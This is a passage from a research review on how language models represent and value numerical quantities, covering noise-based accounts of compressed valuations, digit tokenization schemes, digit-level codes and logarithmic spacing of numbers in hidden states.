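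It is unclear whether those large errors come from the model or the probe. Yuchi and colleagues suspect the probe, because numbers play many roles in a paper and the model may store them along different directions, which a single linear probe can't capture. On short artificial prompts, the median error was 2.3% and R² was above 0.998, but they attribute this accuracy to the probes fitting one very specific format. Estimates based on models' answers instead of their hidden states suggest fairly low noise. Cacioli estimates Weber fractions of 0.20 for Llama-3-8B and 0.53 for Mistral-7B, and using these as rough values of σ gives exponents of 0.97 and 0.84. The Llama estimate has a wide uncertainty range, but even the highest Weber fraction in that range gives an exponent above 0.9.

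The best check uses models whose valuations are known to be flat. If w is 0.2, a model that tries to maximise its winnings should be extremely cautious about gambles, because it underestimates large prizes. In the derivation by Khaw and colleagues, someone is indifferent between a sure amount C and a chance p of winning X when

X / C = (1/p)^(1/w)

To match a certain gain of C, the possible gain X in a 50:50 gamble must be twice C if w is 1 and 32 times C if w is 0.2. The nine models that rated sums of money in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* also chose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles over the same range. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, accepted between 94.3% and 99.9% of the gambles that had the higher expected value. A third of the trials set a possible gain against a smaller certain one, so accepting only those where the possible gain was many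 times larger would have put the acceptance rate well below 94%. These five models read the amounts accurately enough to choose well, so their flat ratings must have another cause.

They may have worked out the expected values by explicit arithmetic, which would bypass an approximate code. Khaw and colleagues allow for the same thing in people, who don't confuse $20 with $22 when both amounts are certain. But this is a weak defense of the hypothesis, because a model that can use the exact digits when choosing between options can also use them when rating. GPT-4o mini fits the noise account better. Its ratings were the flattest, with exponents of 0.03 or less, and it took the gamble 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value. But for noise alone to produce an exponent of 0.03, the model would have to misread quantities by a factor of about 900.

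### Noise and logarithmic utilities

Noise could produce the logarithmic utilities found in forced choices by another route. If a model prefers whichever option seems to involve more lives, and both readings are noisy, it picks the larger number N₁ over N₂ with probability

P = Φ( ln(N₁/N₂) / (√2 × σ) )

This is the Thurstonian choice formula with ln N in place of utility. A model could therefore value every life equally, so that a million lives count a million times as much as one, and researchers who fitted utilities to its choices would still find a logarithmic curve. The curve would measure how reliably the model tells two quantities apart, not how much it values them.

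Utilities estimated from choice frequencies do have this ambiguity, but the amount of noise required is again a problem. For misreading to explain why a model prefers 10 lives to 1 only 87.5% of the time, as in the worked example with a slope of 0.5, σ would have to be 1.4, which means misreading quantities by a factor of four. With a σ of 0.26, the model would choose the 10 lives almost every time. Yuchi and colleagues also report that their models compared numbers in the same notation without error. Misreading the numerals is therefore unlikely to be why a model sometimes chooses to save 1 person rather than 10.

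### Number perception and valuation in people

The idea that imprecise numbers distort valuations has a longer history in research on people. In *Assessing “Economic Value”*, Schley and Peters (2014) tested whether people value money less than proportionally because their sense of a written number's size is inexact. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What’s the Value of a Dollar?*, 76 people said in an online survey how far they would drive, with free petrol, to collect sums such as $5, $30 or $100. They also clicked on a line from 0 to 1,000 to show where various numbers belonged. Those who placed the numbers less exactly had more strongly curved valuations of money, and a second study confirmed this.

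More numerate people also had valuations that were closer to linear, and their performance on the number line seems to explain why. *Estimating everyday risk*, which reused the task and its 11 numbers, notes that numeracy no longer significantly predicted the curvature once Schley and Peters accounted for performance on the line. These are correlations, though, and careful people may do better at both tasks. *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers* argues that the shape of people's answers on such lines need not match the shape of their internal representation. The results support the idea that valuation depends on how people translate numerals into sizes, but they don't show that those sizes lie on a logarithmic scale.

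Khaw and colleagues tested the logarithmic scale more directly. They gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of winning more. They chose awkward figures to encourage the students to estimate instead of calculating. If people judge amounts on a noisy logarithmic scale, their willingness to gamble should depend only on the ratio between the prize and the sure amount. Plotted against this ratio, the students' willingness to gamble followed almost the same curve for every sure amount except $31.40, where the curve was flatter. The noisy-code model also fitted the choices better than standard models in which people have curved utilities and make random errors. Students whose choices were more random tended to be more averse to risk, as the derivation implies.

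The distortions in this work are small. Khaw and colleagues illustrate their model with a participant from a 1951 experiment who could pay 5 cents for a 50:50 chance of a prize. The fair prize was 10 cents, and the participant was indifferent at about 10.7 cents. The values of s and σ that fit the choices, 0.26 and 0.07, imply an exponent of 0.93. This could explain some reluctance to gamble, but it is much too close to 1 to explain why people offer about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If s is taken from the three quantities in the bird survey, noise could produce the survey's exponent only if respondents misread the number of birds by a factor of several hundred thousand.

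Brain research supports a link between imprecise perception of numbers and risk aversion, but less clearly for written numerals. *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations* (Barretto-García and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 64 people judged which of two clouds of coins was larger while in a brain scanner, and later chose between gambles and sure amounts. People who judged the coins less precisely were more averse to risk, with correlations of about 0.3. Participants were also more cautious when payoffs appeared as clouds of coins than as numerals, which fits the idea that noisier perception produces a stronger bias. The precision of number signals in the parietal cortex predicted caution when payoffs were shown as clouds, but the relation was not significant for numerals. This weaker result is more relevant to language models because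 they receive only written numbers.

Correlations between people don't show whether noise causes the caution. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* comes closer to an answer by changing the noise within each person. It presented the options one after another, so people had to hold one in memory, and found that the order changed both how large the same payoff seemed and how willing people were to gamble. The mechanism therefore seems real in people, at least for modest sums, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

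### Predictions for language models

If a compressed number code causes flat valuations in language models, several other things should follow.

1. **Notation.** A model should give flatter valuations when it reads the notation less precisely. "200,000", "two hundred thousand" and "2 × 10^5" are the same number, so a difference in curvature between them would point to the reading of the number and away from any view about what birds are worth. There is some reason to expect a difference. Yuchi and colleagues could read decimals and scientific notation with one probe that they trained on both, but a probe trained on one of them did poorly on the other.

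2. **Units.** If the readout uses the number and neglects the unit, 2,000 kilograms of rescued food should be worth more than 2 tonnes. With a linear readout the gap would be a × ln 1,000, as much as three tenfold increases in quantity. Cacioli found that models represent equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, less similarly than different quantities in the same unit. There is a parallel in people. *The Value of Numbers in Economic Rewards* compared rewards such as 1¢, $1, 100¢ and $100 and found that activity in a brain region involved in number processing varied with the size of the numeral.

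3. **Goods.** The same code would serve for birds, lives and dollars, so valuations of all three should bend by similar amounts. They need not match exactly, because w also depends on how widely the quantities of each good usually vary. A model that is steep for lives and level for birds would be hard to reconcile with the account. So would a slope that changes a great deal within one good, as Qwen3.6 Plus's did for cockroaches.

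4. **Side-by-side presentation.** The curvature should survive when one prompt contains several quantities. The hidden states for the first quantity are the same whether or not others follow it, so later quantities can't decompress it. If the curve straightens, the model must still have had access to the true proportions. People's valuations don't behave like a fixed code in this situation. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020), in *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, found that the curve can bend either way when people compare products side by side, depending on the other options. With tablets of 64, 128 and 256 GB, someone who goes by rank alone gives the two steps equal value, so extra storage seems to matter less at the top. With tablets of 64, 192 and 256 GB, it seems to matter more at the top, which a logarithmic code never produces.

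5. **Changing the magnitude direction.** Moving a hidden state along the magnitude direction by the distance between 2,000 and 20,000 should change the valuation as much as rewriting the digits does, while equally large moves in random directions should do little. This is best tried on forced choices, where quantity visibly affects the answer. Valuations in money could then separate the two readouts. If the readout is linear, each equal step along the direction should add the same number of dollars to the offer, and if it exponentiates, each step should multiply the offer by the same factor.

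## How digit tokens shape the representation of size

A language model has to infer a number's size from its tokens, so its representation of size depends partly on how the tokenizer splits the digits. The number of digits roughly tracks the number's logarithm, and a model could get a compressed scale from that alone. But the exact digits are also available to the model, which makes it harder to attribute valuations that barely rise with quantity to lost information.

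### Ways to split a number

Older models such as GPT-3 and Claude 2.1 left numbers to byte pair encoding, a method that builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pieces of text that most often occur together. The results were haphazard. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example of 710 having its own token while 711 does not. Most newer models follow one of three regular schemes:

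| Scheme | 1234567 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | Mistral 7B, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 123 / 456 / 7 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 1 / 234 / 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) also found multi-digit tokens in the vocabularies of the open models DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and OLMo 2, as described in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) report in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits.

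Researchers have to infer how closed models split numbers into tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used a token counter to study Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. As a number got longer, the token count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on, so these models seem to group digits in threes. The paper treats the groups as starting from the left, but grouping from the right would give the same counts, since a seven-digit number makes three tokens either way.

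The direction of chunking determines what each digit in a token stands for. With chunks from the left, the token 123 means 123,000 in 123456 but 1,230,000 in 1234567. A digit's place value then depends on the length of the whole number, as *IGC* (2025) points out for Llama 3.1. With chunks from the right, the last digit of a token always counts ones, thousands or millions. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for chunking from the right.

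### The bird numbers as tokens

Without commas, the three quantities from the bird survey split as follows:

| Number | One digit per token | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 2 / 000 |
| 20000 | 2 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 00 | 20 / 000 |
| 200000 | 2 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 000 | 200 / 000 |

When a tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 all start with the token 200, and the model cannot tell them apart until the second token. With one digit per token, they share their first four tokens and differ only in how many zeros follow. In both cases, only two extra zeros at the end distinguish 200,000 birds from 2,000, a hundredfold difference.

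Commas change the split. A tokenizer that works from the left turns "2,000" into 2, a comma and 000, and "200,000" into 200, a comma and 000, so the digits fall into the same groups as with chunks from the right. Singh and Strouse used this trick to test whether direction affects arithmetic. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add pairs of numbers with seven to nine digits each:

| Model | Without commas | With commas |
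|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% correct | 97.8% correct |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% correct | 98.9% correct |

Other separators in the same places helped GPT-3.5 about as much as commas did, but separators placed every three digits from the left did not help. The gain therefore came from how the digits were grouped, not from the commas themselves.

When numbers were written without commas, most errors occurred on sums with more digits than either of the numbers being added. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of those sums right, and nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits correct and the fourth wrong. An answer with the right length and the right first three digits is off by less than 1%, so tokenization can cause errors in exact calculation while hardly affecting a model's sense of how large a quantity is.

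Some notations express a number's size through something other than its digit count. "200 thousand" has the same digits as 200, and a word supplies the factor of a thousand. In "2 × 10⁵", the exponent gives the order of magnitude, and the 5 is the whole-number part of the base-10 logarithm. A model that judged size by counting digits would put 200,000 far above "200 thousand". To treat the two as equal, a model has to combine the digits with the word.

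*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) notes that single-digit tokens don't explicitly indicate magnitude, so a model has to infer it from position. The paper proposes adding suffixes to groups of three digits, so that 200000 would be written more like "200 thousand".

The easiest way to test whether notation affects valuations is to add or remove commas, which changes how the digits are grouped and almost nothing else in the prompt.

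### Digit count as a rough logarithm

The length of a whole number N, written in ordinary digits, is

length = floor(log₁₀ N) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down. The three bird numbers have lengths of 4, 5 and 6. Length follows the base-10 logarithm, but in steps. It stays the same from 100,000 to 999,999 and then jumps at 1,000,000.

This stepped scale is close enough to a smooth logarithm to be mistaken for one. If the test numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000, a probe that could read only the number of digits would still account for about 97% of the variation in the logarithm (R² = 1 − 1/36). A close fit may therefore show only that the model encodes the number of digits, so studies of number geometry need to control for digit count.

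A valuation based on the number of digits would also look compressed. At $20 per digit, the offers for the three bird numbers would be $80, $100 and $120, close to the $80, $104 and $128 from the logarithmic curve that starts at $0 for one bird. Quantities that differ by factors of ten can't separate the two accounts, because each tenfold increase adds exactly one digit, but more closely spaced quantities could. If the offers depended on digit count, 90,000 and 99,000 birds would get the same offer, and 101,000 and 900,000 would both get the same higher offer.

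A model that represents only how many digits a number has could still value larger quantities more, as it could with a smooth logarithmic scale. A typical six-digit number is about 100 times as large as a typical four-digit number, so the model could value them in that proportion, with errors among numbers of the same length.

Token count is an even coarser measure of size. With chunks of up to three digits, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 are all two tokens long, or three when written with a comma. A model that judged size by token count alone would make the same offer for all three. No known model is this crude, and Llama 3 is sensitive to the number of digits even when the number of tokens stays the same.

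Schwartz and colleagues' method writes the digit count before each number, so that the model has the number's scale before it processes the first digit. Dutulescu and colleagues report that this improved arithmetic. Their own method, which inserts an extra token whose vector is computed from the number's value, also beat ordinary training on arithmetic. These gains suggest that standard tokens make a number's size harder for models to use than it needs to be, but neither method was tested on valuations.

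### Jumps at 10 and 100

If models register how many digits a number has, they should represent 9 and 10 as further apart than the ratio of the two numbers would suggest. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, March 2026) tested this on six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

The study placed the numbers 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's hidden states over four sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. It then compared these distances with two predictions, the difference between the numbers' logarithms and that difference plus 1 when the two numbers had different numbers of digits. Cacioli repeated the procedure with the numbers 70 to 130, which straddle 100, and with ranges around 15 and 150, where the number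 of digits does not change.

The prediction with the boost fitted better in every model and at every middle layer. This table shows how much it raised the rank correlation with the measured distances, on average across those layers:

| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 150 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 |
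| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 |

The boost at 15, the other control, worsened the fit in all six models. Crossing from one digit to two also explained 5% to 27% of the variation in distance beyond what the logarithm explained. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere in the range.

The larger gains at 100 do not show that the jump is larger there. The natural logarithms of 70 and 130 differ by only 0.62, so a boost of 1 places every pair on opposite sides of 100 further apart than any pair on the same side. Between 4 and 20 the logarithms differ by up to 1.61, so the same boost matters less. The study is good evidence that the jumps exist, but it does not measure their size on the logarithmic scale, because Cacioli fixed the boost in advance instead of estimating it from the data.

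Llama 3 is the most informative case because it encodes every number up to 999 as one token, so going from 99 to 100 doesn't change the number of tokens or anything else directly visible in the input. The model must have learned from text that 100 belongs with the three-digit numbers, perhaps because people use two-digit and three-digit numbers differently. Llama's gain at 100 is also larger than those of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, which all need an extra token there. This counts against Cacioli's suggestion that a change in the number of tokens makes the jump larger.

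The jumps have some effect on behaviour. Four of the models chose the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, and they were slightly more confident when the numbers had different lengths. With the ratio between the numbers held equal, Llama's average gap between the scores of the two answers was 8.39 for pairs of different lengths and 7.77 for pairs of the same length.

Cacioli then pushed Llama's hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5 this changed the gap by 0.62, about 70 times as much as pushes in random directions. At layer 16, where the jump is easier to see in the distances, it changed the gap by only 0.02. Llama therefore uses the difference in length in early layers, and the layers where the jump is clearest contribute little to the comparison.

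If the jumps are the same size at every boundary, they do not make valuations flatter across large changes in quantity. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 crosses one boundary, as does going from 20,000 to 200,000, so both steps get the same boost and a linear readout still gives a logarithmic pattern. The study covered numbers only up to 170, so it is unknown whether the jumps stay the same size among numbers in the thousands.

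### A separate code for each digit

A hidden state contains more than a number's approximate size. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also store the number's individual digits, each on its own circle.

The code places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, with digit t at the angle 2πt/10, so 9 is next to 0. Levy and Geva trained one probe per digit position to map the hidden state to a point on this circle, and read the digit from the point's angle. They used 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 for training and another 200 for testing.

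The probes recovered all of a number's digits 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. They made no errors at Mistral's best layer. Base 10 worked best, while base 5 reached about 70% and the other bases between 2 and 14 stayed below 20%. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number almost never recovered its exact value.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle. This adds 5 modulo 10, so the 7, for example, should become a 2. The model answered with the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, and with something close to it in about half of cases. When they instead changed the value along a straight line, as if the model stored one overall magnitude, it gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. Because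 changing the circles usually missed the exact number, the model may also use other codes, and Levy and Geva allow that a model may hold several redundant representations of the same number.

Arithmetic errors are evidence for the same code. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and about 80% of wrong sums had only one wrong digit. If the correct answer is 833, a typical error is 823 or 633 rather than 834. A system that added approximate magnitudes would often be off by a little and rarely by exactly 200.

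The neurons that do the calculation are also partly divided by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, they ran 347 + 231 (= 578) but replaced the units group's activity with its activity during 261 + 512 (= 773). The answer became 573, with the last digit from the second sum and the rest from the first. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 33% to 68.5% of additions. The groups also exist in Gemma 2, which reads one digit per token, so they do not depend on a particular way of splitting numbers.

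A model can use a number's exact digits and its approximate size together. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues cite research by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. The first path could use a compressed scale even if the model also represents the number in other ways.

### Repeating patterns and the tokenizer

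Exact codes also appear in the embeddings of number tokens, the vectors that the first layer takes as input. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in numerical order and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, had strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 pattern separates odd from even numbers, and the period-10 pattern tracks the last digit.

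A repeating pattern does not guarantee that the digit is easy to read. Even counts of how often each number occurs in text repeat with the same periods, presumably because people prefer round numbers. Fu and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the last digit and scored them from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. The probes scored above 99 on all eight pretrained models tested, including Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text as a small transformer, had even stronger repeating patterns, but its probe did no better than guessing.

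To see where the code comes from, Fu and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters from scratch on addition alone. The clearest comparison uses six-digit sums and two tokenizers, one that split the numbers into three-digit chunks and one that gave most six-digit numbers a single token. Only the model trained with three-digit chunks learned the periods of 2, 5 and 10, and only its probes worked.

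The reason lies in what the model has to compute for each token. With chunks of three digits, every token of the answer satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching chunks of the two numbers and "mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits. If a is 700 and b is 600, for example, the model has to write 300 and carry 1. The result wraps around at 1,000, which rewards a circular code, and since 1,000 is 2³ × 5³, cycles of 2, 5 and 10 fit into it evenly. With one token for the whole number, the sum never wraps around, so nothing pushes the model towards circles.

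The tokenizer influences how a model stores digits, but it is decisive only for models trained on arithmetic alone. Models trained on ordinary text can also learn an exact code from which words and numbers appear together. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each document with numbers from other documents, the score for reading the last digit fell from 85 to 29.

### Whether the exact value survives

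Levy and Geva's probes recover all the digits of most numbers they were not trained on, so the hidden states retain the exact value for numbers up to 2,000. Compression therefore need not lose information, because hidden states for 1,900 and 2,000 can be close together along the magnitude direction and still differ in how they encode the digits.

The evidence for larger numbers is less direct. Fu and colleagues probed the hidden state at the last token of numbers up to 999,999, and their probes scored 92 at reading the last three digits in Llama 3 8B. But in a six-digit number those three digits are Llama's last token, so this doesn't show that the hidden state also contains the leading digits, which matter most for size. They add that the probes extend to the last four digits, which span two tokens.

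Behaviour is more convincing evidence that models can use exact digits. GPT-4 added seven- to nine-digit numbers correctly 98.9% of the time, which requires access to nearly all of their digits. Those digits don't have to fit into one hidden state, because a transformer can also attend to earlier tokens while it generates its answer. Even if the state at the end of "200,000" held only a rough magnitude, the digits would still be available a few tokens earlier.

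This adds to the evidence that flat valuations don't come from an inability to tell large quantities apart. A model may represent the exact number but rely on its approximate size when valuing the birds.

### Writing the answer

Tokenization also affects the answer, because the model has to write its valuation in tokens. A model with one token per digit writes the number in $150 in three steps, and during training it gets a separate correction for each digit. A model with three-digit tokens picks 150 from about a thousand candidates in one step, so it gets a single correction for all three digits.

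In September 2026, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann tested the effects of tokenization by training small transformers, with about 3.4 million parameters, on three-digit addition. They varied the tokens of the question and the answer independently. For example, one model read 347 as three single-digit tokens but had to write 578 as one token. Ordinary language models don't allow this because they use the same tokenizer for input and output.

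How the answer was tokenized affected learning more than how the question was tokenized. Models that wrote the answer one digit per token learned quickly and reliably, whichever way they read the question. Models that wrote the whole number as a single token learned less reliably, and some never reached high accuracy. In this experiment the models wrote the units first, so that they could work out each digit in turn. Probes of the hidden states just before the answer began showed that models writing single digits had worked out only the units, while those writing whole numbers had worked out all three digits.

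When the models instead wrote digits in the normal order, with the hundreds first, those that wrote single digits had to look ahead, because a carry from the tens can change the hundreds. Probes could then decode some of the later digits too, though not reliably. For models that also took single digits as input, probe accuracy was 29% for the second digit and 13% for the third, compared with 10% for guessing.

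A valuation involves no carries, so it doesn't require this kind of planning. A model that writes one digit at a time could start an offer with "1" before determining whether to offer $10, $100 or $1,000. The size of the offer would then depend on when the model stops adding zeros. This is an inference, since nobody has probed models for the number of digits in an offer they are about to write.

Both schemes plausibly favour round, repeated answers, though this is also untested. Standard training treats number tokens as unrelated options, as Dutulescu and colleagues explain, so a model that predicts 79 when the text says 80 gets no credit for being close. It learns how often each sum appears in a given context, which favours common donations such as $50 and $100. A model with three-digit tokens can choose one of these sums in a single step, while a model with single-digit tokens can produce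 it by choosing a 5 or a 1 and then the likely zeros.

Round answers could hide a real response to quantity. Suppose a model answers $50 with a probability of 65% and $100 with a probability of 35% when 2,000 birds are at stake, and the probabilities change to 55% and 45% for 200,000 birds. Its average answer rises from $67.50 to $72.50, but its most likely answer is $50 both times. Researchers who record only the most likely answer would find no sensitivity to scope. They could detect the change by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, or by sampling many answers and taking the average.

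This mechanism applies only when a model writes a sum of money with several digits, so it cannot affect Mazeika and colleagues' A-or-B choices or Alexander and Kling's yes-or-no votes. Output tokens also cannot explain the falling donations in Raiyan's study, where every answer was a single digit under any tokenization scheme.

Differences between models are equally hard to attribute to their tokenizers. In Raiyan's study, donations fell steeply for Llama 3 70B, which uses three-digit tokens, and stayed level for Qwen3-235B, which comes from a family that tokenizes each digit separately. But the two models also differ in size, training data and much else. A fair test would be to train the same model twice, changing only how numbers are tokenized, and compare how the two versions' valuations respond to quantity.

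## Evidence that hidden states hold number size on a compressed scale

Language models store a number's approximate size as well as its digits, and most of the evidence suggests that they store the size on a compressed scale. For numbers between 1 and 1,000, the hidden states of several small open models are spaced roughly by the logarithm of the number. Models also store the size of much larger quantities, such as 200,000 birds or a million lives, but it is less clear how they space them.

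Researchers have measured the spacing between numbers in hidden states by projecting the states onto a line and by comparing the distances between them. They have also trained probes to predict a number's logarithm from hidden states, which tests whether the states encode the number's size but not whether another scale would fit equally well.

### Projecting numbers onto a line

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, reduced each hidden state to a single coordinate and looked at the gaps between numbers. They gave six open models prompts that repeat numbers, such as "12=12, 1004=1004, 95=95, 990=", and took the hidden state at the last equals sign. They kept only the numbers that the model then copied correctly. Along this coordinate, the numbers clustered around powers of ten.

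To get the coordinate, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the hidden states differ most. PCA receives no information about which number each state belongs to, so it cannot impose a scale of its own. The team then averaged the coordinates in each cluster and fitted an index β to the gaps between neighbouring clusters:

gap after cluster i ≈ α × β^i

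If β is 10, each gap between successive powers of ten is ten times as long as the last, as on a linear scale. If β is 1, the gaps are equal and the scale is logarithmic. If β is below 1, the gaps shrink and the compression is stronger than logarithmic. A β between 1 and 10 corresponds to a power of N with exponent log₁₀ β, so position grows roughly as N^0.3 when β is 2.

The table gives the index for each model, together with the results of another projection method (PLS) and a control with random letters:

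| Model | Numbers, PCA | Numbers, PLS | Random letters, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 1.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.47 |

According to PCA, every model's scale is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. In five of the six models, the numbers also fall in almost perfect order along the main direction, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.97. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation is only 0.41, so the numbers are poorly ordered and the model's compression index means little. The main direction accounts for 31% to 60% of the variation between hidden states, so much of the difference between numbers lies in other directions.

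Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction that best follows a target chosen by the researchers, here the number itself. All six models look less compressed with PLS than with PCA, although Mistral's index is very unstable, with a standard deviation of 8.28. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that the target stretches the scale, because PLS selects whatever direction spreads the numbers out evenly, and that PCA better preserves the model's own layout.

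That is a good reason to use PCA to describe the layout, but it doesn't show which direction affects valuations. A model's later layers can also use one direction without the others, and training reinforces the use of whichever direction helps predict the next token. If a model valued N birds in proportion to N^0.3, as an index of 2 would allow, its offer would quadruple between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. That valuation would still be compressed, but it would rise far more steeply than the one in the bird survey.

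The PLS fits are weaker evidence than they look, though. They account for 67% to 81% of the variation in the target, but when numbers are clustered around powers of ten, nearly all of that variation comes from the largest cluster. A direction that only separated the largest numbers from the rest would fit very well, even if it didn't order the other numbers by size.

Larger numbers usually take up more tokens, so the team controlled for length by replacing the numbers with random strings of letters of matching lengths. The index fell below 1 in five of the six models, even though a random string has no numerical size to compress. Pythia and Mistral also put the strings mostly in order of length, with rank correlations of 0.89, and Pythia's index was almost the same for letters as for numbers.

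AlQuabeh and colleagues reply that numbers form a much clearer line than letters do. For strings of letters, the main direction explains only 16% to 24% of the variation, and the other four models order the strings poorly. This suggests that the models represent more about numbers than their length. But the index cannot distinguish size from length, because a model that stored only the number of digits would also space powers of ten equally and so have an index of about 1.

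### Distances between numbers

Comparing distances between hidden states does not require choosing a direction. In the study of Weber's law, Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, such as "The number 70 is a quantity", and averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences. Cacioli then measured the distance between the averaged states for each of the 325 pairs of numbers at every layer.

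Cacioli compared these distances with two predictions. A linear scale puts 100 and 1,000 a hundred times as far apart as 1 and 10, while a logarithmic scale puts the two pairs equally far apart. At Llama 3 8B's best layers, the rank correlation with the measured distances was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The linear prediction still correlates with the distances because it orders many of them the same way as the logarithmic one. For example, both put 1 closer to 10 than to 1,000.

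The logarithmic prediction also fit best at every layer in the second half of Llama and Mistral 7B. A later test on Qwen 2.5 7B had the same result, though the fit was weaker, with correlations of up to about 0.79 at most layers.

Cacioli then let the amount of compression vary, by fitting distances of the form

distance = a + b × |n₁^e − n₂^e|

An exponent e of 1 gives a linear scale, 0.5 gives a square-root scale, and values close to 0 give an almost logarithmic one. The best-fitting exponent was about 0.01 in all three models. At that value, each tenfold step is only 2% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an index of 1.02 on AlQuabeh and colleagues' measure. Because the result was the same for three different models, 0.01 may have been the lowest exponent the fitting procedure could return. If so, the real compression could be stronger than logarithmic, as PCA suggests for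 Pythia and GPT-2.

This exponent describes spacing inside the model and is different from the magnitude exponent of a valuation. Cacioli notes that it is below the range of exponents found for the human senses, which runs from about 0.33 for brightness to 3.5 for electric shock. But the human exponents come from people's reports of what they perceived, so they include the human equivalent of a readout, which distances between hidden states leave out.

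Several controls make a trivial explanation unlikely:

- **Digit count.** The logarithm of the number accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances on its own, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%.
- **Token count.** Llama reads 25 of the 26 numbers as single tokens, so the spacing cannot come from how many tokens each number has.
- **Word frequency.** Cacioli repeated the analysis with 26 nouns that were about as probable as the numbers. Their distances followed their meanings and hardly reflected their frequencies.
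- **Instruction training.** The base version of Llama 3 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, had the same layout. The scale therefore seems to come from learning to predict text.

The letter control in AlQuabeh and colleagues' study left open the possibility that the compression comes only from counting digits. The digit-count result indicates that counting digits does not fully explain the compression for numbers up to 1,000.

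Cacioli cautions that any smooth compression would produce similar rank correlations, so the results show that distances are compressed but not that the model stores a logarithm. The fitted exponent counts against a square-root scale, but it does not rule out a scale made of several straight segments, each shallower than the last, because Cacioli did not test such curves.

The logarithm also describes the broad layout better than the fine detail. In Cacioli's study of jumps at 10 and 100, the best correlation with a smooth logarithmic scale for the numbers from 70 to 130 was 0.44 in Llama and 0.14 in Mistral, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 for the numbers from 4 to 20. The jump at 100 explains part of the shortfall, but accounting for it raised the correlations only to 0.68 and 0.32. A logarithmic code therefore describes reasonably well how a model separates 10 lives from 1,000, but not how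 it separates 100 from 120.

Cacioli found the same kind of spacing for durations from one second to a year and for lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. These results are weaker evidence about numbers because the phrases used different units, and the hidden state came from the end of each phrase. For "5 minutes", it came from the word "minutes", so some of the order may reflect only that minutes are longer than seconds and shorter than hours.

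### Probes and the meaning of "linear"

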